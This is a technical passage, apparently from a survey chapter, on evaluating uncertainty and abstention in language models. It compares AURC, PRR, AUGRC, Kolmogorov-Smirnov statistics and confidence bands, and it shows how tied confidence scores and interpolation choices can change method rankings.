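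Some models are trained to reply "I don't know" and produce no confidence score to threshold, so each has a single point of coverage and risk instead of a curve. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why such points are hard to compare. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first gets fewer wrong (0.05% against 8%) and the second gets more right (72% against 4.95%). We can't tell from these figures which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

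Changing the training reward doesn't reliably produce other combinations of error rate and coverage. TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, assigns a reward of +1 to a correct answer, −1 to a wrong one, and an adjustable value to abstention. When Zhang and colleagues raised the abstention reward from −1 to −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and further increases changed it little. Adding a confidence threshold to the trained model yields only part of a curve, because the threshold can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model declined to give.

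They therefore compare risk at matched coverage. If the trained model answers k questions, the threshold-based system gives its k most confident answers, and the two risks are directly comparable. When both systems start from the same model, the risk at coverage c splits exactly into

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate on all questions. G_ans is the net number of errors that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. G_ans measures better answering, and G_dis measures better choices about when to abstain.

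With Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions with a risk of 16.2%. At the same coverage, the untrained model with a semantic entropy threshold had a risk of 22.1%. The two were almost equally good at choosing what to withhold (G_dis was 86.2% for TruthRL and 86.8% for semantic entropy), so TruthRL's 5.9-point advantage came from better answers. Over three models and three datasets, G_dis averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If TruthRL had been compared only with that weaker score, training would have appeared to teach the models to abstain better.

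Zhang and colleagues then trained the same starting models only to answer correctly and added a threshold on a correctness probe. At matched coverage, the average risk of this method was 1.5 points lower than that of TruthRL, 8.1 lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 lower than UCPO, the three kinds of abstention training they tested. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3 8B, where it was about 5 points, while TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models. Abstention training can therefore be competitive at the coverage it happens to produce, but a developer who needs a different coverage has to use a threshold.

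Matching coverage controls for how often a model answers, but risk is still needed to measure whether it chose the right questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3 4B chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 81.8% if it had always chosen to solve. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the right decision on 87.8% of problems.

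## Areas under rejection curves: AURC, PRR and AUGRC

A developer who knows what coverage or error rate a system needs can compare scores at that operating point. Researchers who propose a score for general use don't know where others will set the threshold, so many of them average over the whole risk-coverage curve. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) proposed the area under this curve, AURC, as a metric for confidence scores. At the time, some researchers used the Brier score for this and others used AUROC.

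### Average risk over all coverages

Arrange the N answers from most to least confident, and let R_k be the share of errors among the first k. If no scores are tied, AURC is the mean of these risks:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

In the ten-answer example, the ten risks add up to 3.58 for score A and 2.18 for score B, so their AURCs are 0.358 and 0.218. Lower is better, so B is much better than A on this metric, although both have an AUROC of 0.75. A random order has an expected risk of 0.4 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also 0.4, only slightly worse than score A's.

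Many papers instead report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC, or AURAC in some papers). It equals one minus AURC, which is 0.642 for A and 0.782 for B. The same score is always better by both measures if researchers compute them the same way.

AURC values from different papers are not always comparable. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the plain mean above. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the coverage range, from 1/N to 1. This would give 0.320 for A and 0.220 for B, because the point at the lowest coverage, where A does worst, gets half the weight it has in the plain mean. The difference is negligible on a test set of thousands. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022)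 found more serious faults in two earlier implementations, which mishandled tied scores or the end of the curve.

### The weight of a single error

An error at rank i is among the accepted answers whenever the system accepts i or more of them. If it accepts k answers, the error adds 1/k to the risk. Averaged over all coverages, the error therefore contributes

w_i = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N) ≈ ln(N/i) / N

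and AURC is the sum of these weights over all the errors. Score A's error at rank 1 contributes (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10 = 0.293, while its other three errors together contribute 0.065. One answer thus accounts for 82% of A's AURC. Score B's errors, at ranks 4, 6, 8 and 10, contribute 0.110, 0.065, 0.034 and 0.010.

The logarithm approximates the weight poorly at the top of a short list (0.230 instead of 0.293), but it shows how the weights behave in larger tests. Among 10,000 answers, an error at rank 1 weighs more than 90 times as much as any error in the least confident tenth.

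The weights of all N ranks add up to 1, so *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) describes AURC as a redistribution of the ordinary error rate. For a whole population of questions, the paper derives a weight of −ln(1 − G) for each answer, where G is the share of answers whose confidence is no higher. The average weight is 1, the median answer has a weight of 0.69, and the weight grows without limit as G approaches 1.

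### Removing the effect of accuracy

A less accurate model has more errors to add up, so its AURC is usually higher even if its score is just as good at finding them. Geifman and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking, one that puts every error below every correct answer. With an error rate r and n answers, that area is

AURC_perfect = (1/n) × Σ i / (n(1 − r) + i), for i from 1 to rn

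For a large test, this is close to r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). In the ten-answer example, the exact value is (1/7 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10)/10 = 0.113. Subtracting it from a score's AURC gives the excess AURC, which is 0.245 for A and 0.105 for B. Phillips and colleagues used excess AURC for language models in 2026.

Geifman and colleagues expected this subtraction to allow meaningful comparisons across problems, but excess AURC still depends on accuracy. For a random score it is about 0.09 if the model is wrong 10% of the time and 0.31 if it is wrong 40% of the time, although the score is equally useless in both cases. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, divide by the gap between random and perfect rankings:

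normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC_perfect) / (r − AURC_perfect)

A perfect ranking now gets 0 and a random one about 1. The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, reverses this scale:

PRR = (AURC_random − AURC) / (AURC_random − AURC_perfect)

PRR equals one minus normalised AURC when it is computed over the whole curve with correct-or-wrong labels. Score A gets (0.4 − 0.358)/(0.4 − 0.113) = 0.15, and score B gets 0.63. A negative PRR means that rejecting the least confident answers is worse than rejecting at random. Malinin and Gales call such uncertainty estimates "perverse".

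Bakman and colleagues chose PRR as their main metric because they consider it robust to differences in the share of wrong answers. Only the two ends of the PRR scale are robust in this way, and values between them can change with the error rate. Suppose a score ranks half of the wrong answers below every correct one and scatters the other half at random among the correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.75 at any error rate. For a large test, the other metrics are as follows.

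| Model's error rate | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.266 | 0.173 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.698 | 0.220 | 0.32 |

As the error rate rises from 10% to 80%, excess AURC more than quadruples and PRR falls by a third. PRR is therefore better for comparing results across datasets, but a PRR gap of 0.1 between an easy dataset and a hard one may come from differences in the model's accuracy alone. For the same reason, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, interpret excess AURC alongside the classifier's performance without abstention.

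### Versions of PRR

Most papers give the same formula for PRR, using areas under a curve of average quality rather than risk, but they differ in how much of the curve they include. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), which tests programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, defines the curve for rejection rates from 0 to 1. Vashurin and colleagues specify no cut-off in the definition for their benchmark. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) and *ReDAct* (2026) stop at 50% rejection, to keep excessive rejection from inflating the quality of what remains. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) also stops there, on the grounds that few real applications could reject more than half of their answers.

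The practical argument is stronger. Rejecting answers at random doesn't raise the expected quality of the rest, and PRR already measures each score against that baseline. Any improvement at high rejection rates therefore comes from the ranking.

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses only the first 10% of the curve for one speech dataset and the first 30% for another, to reflect how many hallucinations each dataset contains.

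These cut-offs can reverse a comparison. Averaged over coverages from 50% to 100%, the risk is 0.249 for score A and 0.321 for score B, so A is now better. If the curve stops at 30% rejection, A gets a perfect PRR of 1, because its three least confident answers are all wrong and a perfect ranking could do no better with three rejections. A's most confident answer is also wrong, but no threshold in that range rejects it.

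Papers also define the curve differently. According to Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, the curves in Malinin and Gales's work correspond to counting accepted errors as a share of all answers, including the rejected ones. With correct-or-wrong labels, the ratio of areas then equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.50 for both scores.

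| What the curve plots | Rejection rates included | PRR of score A | PRR of score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk among accepted answers | All | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Risk among accepted answers | Up to 50% | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Risk among accepted answers | Up to 30% | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Accepted errors as a share of all answers | All | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A paper that reports "PRR" without the range and the curve therefore omits information that could determine which method is best, because the two risk curves cross. Cattelan and Silva point out that a single area can't show that they cross.

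Kang and colleagues report AUROC and PRR for 16 methods, with PRR based on the precision of the retained answers. On trivia questions with GPT-4o mini, kernel language entropy, a refinement of semantic entropy, had a higher AUROC than a method that checks answers through Google searches (0.820 versus 0.779) but a lower PRR (0.635 versus 0.673). With Llama 3 8B, three methods based on sampled answers had AUROCs within 0.01 of each other, and the one with the highest AUROC had the lowest PRR. The version of PRR that equals 2 × AUROC − 1 would have ranked the methods in the same order as AUROC.

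AURC results can also be hard to reproduce when a paper doesn't state the coverage range it used. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a finding that one low-compute signal, whether entropy falls steadily over the steps of a model's reasoning, beat all others on AURC. In the original study, entropy fell steadily on 73.7% of 300 problems. Some of that study's results looked as if the area had been computed only up to 73.7% coverage, but it reported an AURC of 0.068 for a perfect ranking, and stopping at that coverage would have given about 0.01.

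The reproduction therefore computed both areas, and the general claim failed under both. The claim did hold under both for Qwen 7B on school mathematics, the combination closest to the original conditions. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, it held only if the area stopped at 73.7%.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues object to averaging selective risk at all. Selective risk covers only accepted answers, which suits a patient who wants to know how far to trust an accepted diagnosis. Before anyone has chosen a threshold, they argue, the relevant quantity is the chance that a new case will be both wrong and accepted. They call this the generalised risk:

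generalised risk(t) = (wrong answers with confidence ≥ t) / N

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. Traub and colleagues interpret it as the average rate of undetected failures over all thresholds. Generalised risk cannot exceed coverage, so AUGRC lies between 0 and ½. Traub and colleagues report it multiplied by 1,000, while *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports it without that factor.

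AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC. To see why, set the threshold at the confidence of a randomly drawn answer and draw a second answer. AUGRC is the chance that the second answer is wrong and has the higher confidence. Both answers are wrong with probability (1 − acc)², and the second then has the higher confidence half of the time. With probability acc × (1 − acc), the first is correct and the second is wrong, and the wrong one then has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC. Adding the two cases gives

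AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

In the ten-answer example, the AUGRC is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4²/2 = 0.14 for both scores. A random order would give 0.20 and a perfect order 0.08. Software that averages the ten generalised risks, instead of joining them with straight lines and computing the area underneath, returns 0.16 for both scores.

An error's weight in AUGRC falls linearly from the top rank to the bottom. Among 10,000 answers, an error at rank 1 weighs twice as much as one in the middle, compared with about 14 times as much in AURC.

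At a fixed accuracy, AUGRC depends only on AUROC and falls as AUROC rises. Scores that rate the same answers share the same accuracy, so ranking them by AUGRC gives the same order as ranking them by AUROC. This applies to many comparisons of uncertainty methods for language models, which test many scores on one set of answers. The orders can differ only when researchers average over datasets, because AUGRC multiplies each difference in AUROC by acc × (1 − acc), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and about 0.05 at 95%.

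AUGRC is more informative when the models differ, as they do in the paper on semantic-level rewards, where training changes the answers as well as the confidence. AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same, but AURC does not always do so. If the answer at rank 5 under score B were also wrong, B would have an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.72, both lower than A's 60% and 0.75. Its AURC would still be better than A's, at 0.302 compared with 0.358, but its AUGRC would be worse, at 0.195 compared with 0.14.

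Traub and colleagues also found that F1-AUC, an area that combines precision and recall at each threshold, can fall as accuracy rises. With a perfect ranking, it peaks at an accuracy of about 56%. By their formula, a model that is always right gets 0.61, while one that is right 56% of the time gets 0.71.

A low AUGRC can still come from either accurate answers or good confidence scores. A model with 90% accuracy and random confidence has an AUGRC of 0.05, while a model with 60% accuracy whose confidence ranks every correct answer above every error has 0.08. The first model does let fewer errors through on average, but a researcher comparing confidence scores would wrongly conclude from these figures that the random one works better.

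Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets to test how much the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters in practice. Several scores require a differently trained network, so accuracy varied. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set and averaged each score's rank over them. The three best scores differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of the six datasets. They tuned some settings separately for each metric, which could explain some of the differences, but the rankings still differed when both metrics used the same settings.

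### How much a confident error should count

Traub and colleagues compared two scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The score from a network trained with the option to abstain had higher accuracy and AUROC, but worse AURC, than one based on the entropy of repeated predictions. The abstaining network made 446 errors, and four very confident ones caused the main peaks in its risk curve, up to about 27% coverage. Both scores' confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabeled images, so AURC's heavy weight on the top of the ranking mainly magnified mistakes in the dataset here.

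Herzog and colleagues decided against using AUGRC as a main metric because they wanted the extra weight that AURC gives to confident errors. They study classifiers that label Android apps as harmless or malicious and pass doubtful ones to an analyst. A confident error is accepted at almost any threshold, so no analyst sees it, whereas a low-confidence error goes to an analyst once the threshold is raised slightly. Across their tests, the two metrics ranked the classifiers' confidence scores in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Even with a correlation this high, the top scores can change order, as they did in the image experiments.

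Label quality may explain part of the disagreement. Herzog and colleagues used a dataset that leaves out apps flagged by only one antivirus engine, which removes many of the doubtful labels. Confident errors can also come from real faults in the score. Cattelan and Silva describe an ImageNet classifier whose error rate rose as coverage fell and never dropped below 5%. After they rescaled the outputs used to compute its confidence, without retraining it, it reached a 2% error rate at 55% coverage. The labels had not changed, so wrong labels can't have been the main cause of its confident errors.

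For generated text, label errors are common enough to take the objection seriously. If labels flip at random with probability p, the expected AURC is

p + (1 − 2p) × AURC

so the order of scores on the same answers survives on average. With 10% flips, A's expected AURC would be 0.386 and B's 0.274, and the gap between them would shrink by a fifth. A single test is less forgiving, because the result depends on which of the most confident answers happen to have a wrong label. Truly wrong answers are rare there if the score is any good, so false labels make up a large share of the apparent errors. Fortunately, the same concentration of weight makes checking cheap. A researcher can read the twenty most confident "errors" of each method by hand, correct the labels and recompute the area.

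When the labels have been checked, AURC's emphasis on the most confident answers suits a user who will accept only those. It is less suitable for a system that has to answer 80% of questions, because half the range AURC averages over lies below 50% coverage. Evaluating such a system requires an area over the relevant range or the risk at the chosen coverage. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications that rule out some coverages.

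Neither area accounts for how harmful each error is. If a wrong drug dose and a wrong film date swap places in the confidence order, every selective risk stays the same. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this for AURC and for any other metric that depends only on which ranks contain errors. It also shows that AURC and a measure of utility can rank two systems in opposite orders.

### Estimating AURC from small samples

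AURC on a test set estimates the value for all questions of that kind, and in small tests the estimate tends to be too high. A perfect ranking of a model with 40% errors has an AURC of 0.113 with ten answers but about 0.094 with very many. Zhou and colleagues trace the bias to the weights that AURC gives answers based on their confidence rank. An answer's rank in a small sample only roughly indicates its rank in the population, and on average the sample weights are too large for less confident answers and too small for very confident ones. A useful score puts most errors among the less confident answers, so errors usually get too much weight overall.

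Sampling also makes the weights noisy, most of all near the top. For an answer at confidence percentile β in a sample of n, the mean squared error of its weight is approximately

β / (n(1 − β) + 1)

With 100 answers, the typical error in an answer's estimated weight is about 0.1 at the median, where the true weight is 0.69, and about 0.7 at the 99th percentile, where the true weight is 4.6.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the error of the whole estimate shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n), a rate slightly slower than the usual 1/√n. They also divided test sets of images and Amazon reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 items and compared each batch's estimates with the AURC of the full set. The usual estimate and a variant both approached the full-set value as the batches grew. The variant uses the weights −ln(1 − rank/(n + 1)), where the least confident answer has rank 1, and always gives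 a slightly lower result than the usual estimate. A simpler substitute called SELE, designed as a lower bound, stayed too low on the reviews even in large batches, and doubling it tended to make it too high.

Even though these averages converge, a small test may not reliably compare two methods. In a test of 150 answers, about the size that Phillips and colleagues used for each model and dataset, one wrong label on the most confident answer adds 0.037 to AURC. The paired bootstrap described for AUROC works here too.

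Researchers who split their data into several parts also have to decide whether to average the parts' AURCs or compute one AURC from the pooled answers. The Pap smear paper adjusts confidence values separately in each of five parts, so the same value could mean different things in different parts. It therefore averages the five AURCs for its comparisons and uses the pooled curve only as an illustration, warning that averaging and pooling can give appreciably different results.

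## Cumulative score distributions and scores with few distinct values

An area under a curve averages over thresholds, so it doesn't show how well a score works at each one. Researchers can keep this detail by plotting the cumulative distribution of confidence separately for correct and wrong answers. These two curves and the model's accuracy determine the coverage and selective risk at any threshold.

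### Reading the two curves

Let F₁(t) be the share of correct answers with confidence below t, and F₀(t) the share of wrong answers with confidence below t. These are the answers that a system with threshold t rejects. If the model's accuracy is acc, then as shares of all questions

correct answers rejected = acc × F₁(t)

errors accepted = (1 − acc) × (1 − F₀(t))

coverage(t) = acc × (1 − F₁(t)) + (1 − acc) × (1 − F₀(t))

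and the selective risk is the errors accepted divided by the coverage. The table gives both curves for the ten-answer example, with the gap F₀ − F₁ between them.

| Threshold | A: correct rejected | A: wrong rejected | A: gap | B: correct rejected | B: wrong rejected | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
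| 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.60, score A rejects no correct answers and accepts a quarter of the wrong ones. If 60% of answers are correct, the accepted errors make up 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of all questions, so coverage is 70% and risk is 14%. A developer can reuse the two curves at a different accuracy, though harder questions may also change the curves.

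Plotting 1 − F₁ against 1 − F₀ gives the ROC curve. *Arrow plot*, a paper on selecting genes from expression data, writes this as a single function. In the notation used here, if x is the share of wrong answers accepted, the share of correct answers accepted is

ROC(x) = 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − x))

where F₀⁻¹ finds the threshold that rejects a given share of the wrong answers. The ROC curve no longer shows the thresholds themselves. If a model squeezed all its confidences into the range from 0.90 to 0.99 without changing their order, the ROC curve would stay the same, but the cumulative curves would show that a threshold of 0.80 now rejects nothing.

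### The largest gap

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. Scores A and B both have an AUROC of 0.75, but the KS statistic is 0.75 for A, at a threshold of 0.60, and 0.50 for B, at a threshold of 0.85. At those thresholds, A rejects three-quarters of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones, while B rejects all of the wrong answers and half of the correct ones.

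The threshold with the largest gap is the best choice only for a user who minds losing 1% of the correct answers as much as accepting 1% of the wrong ones. When a model is 90% accurate, 1% of its correct answers is nine times as many as 1% of its wrong ones. A user who can't tolerate any errors might prefer B at 0.85, despite its smaller gap.

*Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported KS statistics and AUROCs for several uncertainty scores on 2,500 correct and 2,500 wrong trivia answers from a small Llama model. By both measures, scores based on token probabilities separated the two groups poorly (AUROC 0.64 to 0.66), and scores based on the spread of sampled answers separated them better (0.73 to 0.80). Because the paper selected equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the selective risk in use can't be calculated from its sample without the model's original accuracy.

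They also suggest looking for a small p-value, which is a weak requirement in a test this large. With 2,500 answers in each group, a gap of about 0.04 is significant at the 5% level, although a score with a gap that small is nearly useless. In small tests the gap itself is misleading, because it is the maximum over many thresholds. For a worthless score tested on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the largest gap averages about 0.12.

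### Where curves cross

Score A's two curves cross between 0.85 and 0.90. With a threshold above the crossing, the system accepts a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, so the selective risk is higher than the 40% error rate of answering everything. Score B's curves never cross, so its selective risk never exceeds 40%.

AUROC does not show this because area above the diagonal offsets area below it. AUROC minus 0.5 is the area between the ROC curve and the diagonal, with any area below the diagonal counted as negative. For A, the area is 0.281 above the diagonal and 0.031 below it, which leaves 0.25. B also gets 0.25, but has no area below the diagonal.

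In more extreme cases the two regions can cancel out. If half the wrong answers had higher confidence than every correct answer and the other half had lower confidence, the AUROC would be 0.5, the same as a random score, but a rule that accepted only answers with mid-range confidence would make no errors. A raw measure such as answer length could behave like this if very short and very long answers were both often wrong. *Effect of non-linearity of a predictor on the shape and magnitude* describes the same problem for medical predictors that have a U-shaped relation to the outcome. The ROC curve becomes S-shaped and crosses the diagonal, and the AUROC is biased towards 0.5. The paper recommends inspecting the shape of the curve as well as reporting the area.

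The ROC curves of two scores can also cross, as A's and B's do. B is better at thresholds of 0.85 and above, and A is better from 0.40 to 0.70.

### Confidence bands

Each curve is an estimate from a finite sample. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a band that contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − δ. As *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) states it, the band extends

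ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

above and below the observed curve, where n is the number of independent observations. The result dates from 1956, with a constant that Massart improved to the best possible value in 1990.

For the wrong answers' curve, n is the number of wrong answers. With 100 of them and 95% confidence, ε is 0.14. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right, and some threshold accepts 200 correct answers and no wrong ones. The observed risk is zero, but the true share of wrong answers accepted could be as high as 14% within the band. Accepted wrong answers would then make up 2.7% of all answers, and the risk among accepted answers would be about 6%.

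If the developer had fixed this one threshold before the test, the Clopper-Pearson bound would limit the risk to 1.5%. The DKW band is wider partly because it holds at every threshold at once, so the developer may choose the threshold after seeing the curve. It is also wider because its width is the same everywhere, although a share near 0 or 1 varies less between samples than one near a half. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) reviews sharper, variable-width bands. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proves a version that adapts to the part of the curve in question, and another that covers the whole curve but adds a logarithmic factor.

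Estimating very low error rates requires large samples with any of these methods. Narrowing the DKW band to ±1 percentage point takes about 18,400 wrong answers, and a model that is right 95% of the time would have to answer about 370,000 questions to produce that many. So if the wrong answers' curve reaches 1 well before the top of the confidence scale, that is only weak evidence that a high threshold eliminates errors.

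### Tied scores

When several answers have the same confidence, a threshold accepts all of them or none. The cumulative curves jump at that value, and the ROC curve moves from one point to another with nothing in between. The usual practice is to join the two points with a straight line, which *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) calls a "walk along the diagonal". This counts each tied pair as half in AUROC.

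Ties can improve a score's results. Suppose we round A's top seven confidences to one value and its bottom three to another. The confident wrong answer is now tied with all six correct answers, so its six pairs count for 3 instead of 0. The AUROC rises from 18/24 to 21/24, or from 0.75 to 0.875. Rounding B in the same way lowers its AUROC to 0.67. In general, a score with only two values has an AUROC of

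(1 + gap) / 2

where the gap is F₀ − F₁ at the threshold between them. Rounding A at its largest gap preserves its best threshold and hides the mistake at the top. But the system can now answer either seven questions or all ten, and a user who wants 80% or 90% coverage no longer has a threshold for it.

AURC needs a rule for ties, because the usual formula accepts one more answer at each step. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* states the assumption of no ties explicitly. Two papers deal with ties by averaging over every possible order of the tied answers. If n answers with k errors come before a tied group of g answers with b errors, the expected risk after accepting j answers from the group is

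E[risk] = (k + j × b/g) / (n + j)

*ShiftGuard* (2026) uses this for image classifiers, and *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) uses it for a score with only three values. The second paper warns that sorting tied answers by correctness would make the risk look lower than it is. For the rounded score A, the AURC would be 0.113, the value for a perfect ranking, if the software happened to list the correct answers first, and 0.358 if it listed the wrong answer first. The average over all orders is 0.198. The same average for the rounded score B is 0.310, so rounding alone has reversed the two scores' order on AURC.

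*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* attributes one of the faults it found to tied scores. The software treated every answer as a separate step, even when scores were equal, so the order of tied answers added noise to the area, especially where many confidences were exactly 0 or 1.

### Stated confidence takes few values

Ties are common in language-model evaluations because models repeat a few round numbers when asked for their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini answered 100 on 68% of the questions. The models' answers still clustered near the top when the scale started at 60.

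*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a benchmark of 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. For several models, P(True) was also close to 1 on most answers. But values such as 0.9991 and 0.9998 can still be ranked, so P(True) scores like these tie only if the evaluation software rounds them.

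### Steps and straight lines

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) studies how tied confidence scores affect AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. On SST-2, a set of 872 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B stated only eight distinct confidences, and more than half were exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%, so a system that needed 98% had to reject another 16% of the answers because it was a tenth of a point short.

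They then computed AUARC with linear and stepwise interpolation, averaging over SST-2 and three other classification datasets. Linear interpolation joins the available thresholds with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next threshold. The table also shows how many answers had one of the five most common confidence values.

| Confidence method | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps | Answers at the five most common values |
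|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) | 92% |
| Stated confidence with two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) | 93% |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) | 45% |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) | 0% |

Consistency sampling, which uses the share of four sampled answers that agree, fell from first to last. Merdjanovska and colleagues report in an appendix that with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it fell from first to last of the four methods that could be tested. The token probability, which has almost no ties, did not change.

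Most of the inflation for consistency sampling probably comes from the end of the curve, where the system rejects everything and accuracy is set to 1 by convention. Suppose all four samples agree on 80% of the questions, and 70% of those answers are correct. No threshold can separate these answers, but a straight line from 70% accuracy to 100% gives them an average accuracy of 85%. The extra 0.15 over 80% of the curve adds 0.12 to the area, close to the drop of 0.125 in the table.

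The curve should be drawn in steps for a system with a fixed threshold, because such a system can't operate at any point between two thresholds. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that published code often uses scikit-learn's general-purpose area function, which joins the points with straight lines instead. The error is negligible for scores with thousands of distinct values. It matters when a paper compares such scores with stated confidence or agreement among a few samples, because it favors only the methods with ties.

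### Breaking ties at random

A system can reach the points between thresholds if it accepts tied answers at random. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that when a target coverage falls inside a group of cases with equal risk, an optimal rule can accept each case in the group with a set probability. On a finite test set, accepting tied answers this way gives the expected risk in the formula above.

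That formula doesn't produce a straight line between thresholds. Suppose one threshold accepts 20% of the answers, all correct, and the next accepts everything, with 60% accuracy. At 60% coverage, a straight line gives an accuracy of 80%. Random selection would accept the first 20% and half of the remaining answers, 50% of which are correct, so accuracy would be 67%. A step curve would give 60%. Straight lines are exact on the ROC curve, where random selection adds correct and wrong answers in fixed proportions, but they overestimate accuracy on the accuracy-rejection curve. Merdjanovska and colleagues say that the LM-Polygraph software approximates linear interpolation because it breaks ties at random. The approximation is reasonable for small groups of tied answers but not for large ones. It is least reasonable for the most confident group, where random selection keeps the expected accuracy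 constant.

Random tie-breaking would also have solved most of the problem on SST-2. The published figures imply that the 140 answers between the two thresholds contained about seven errors. Rejecting 22 of those answers at random would have brought the expected accuracy to 98% while rejecting only 26% of all answers, instead of 39.7%. But the system would then treat answers with identical confidence differently, which may be hard to justify to users.

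Random tie-breaking lets researchers compare methods at exactly the same coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* compared a learned filter for mathematics answers with a simpler yes-or-no signal. One of the filter's inputs was the agreement among five samples, so many answers were tied. On school mathematics with Qwen 7B, the filter was supposed to match the simpler signal's coverage of 59%, but its threshold accepted whole groups of tied answers, so its coverage was 87%. In the original analysis, the filter showed no clear advantage for any model. With exact coverage and random tie-breaking, averaged over 100 draws, it reduced false positives by 1.4 percentage points on school mathematics and 15.5 on harder problems, and both intervals excluded zero. The comparison was registered in advance, but the tie rule was chosen after the mismatch was found, so this result is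 less secure than a fully planned one.

*Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* evaluates the two uses separately. It measures risk at an exact coverage for a batch of predictions. It also applies a threshold fixed on development data and reports the resulting coverage.

### Restoring resolution with token probabilities

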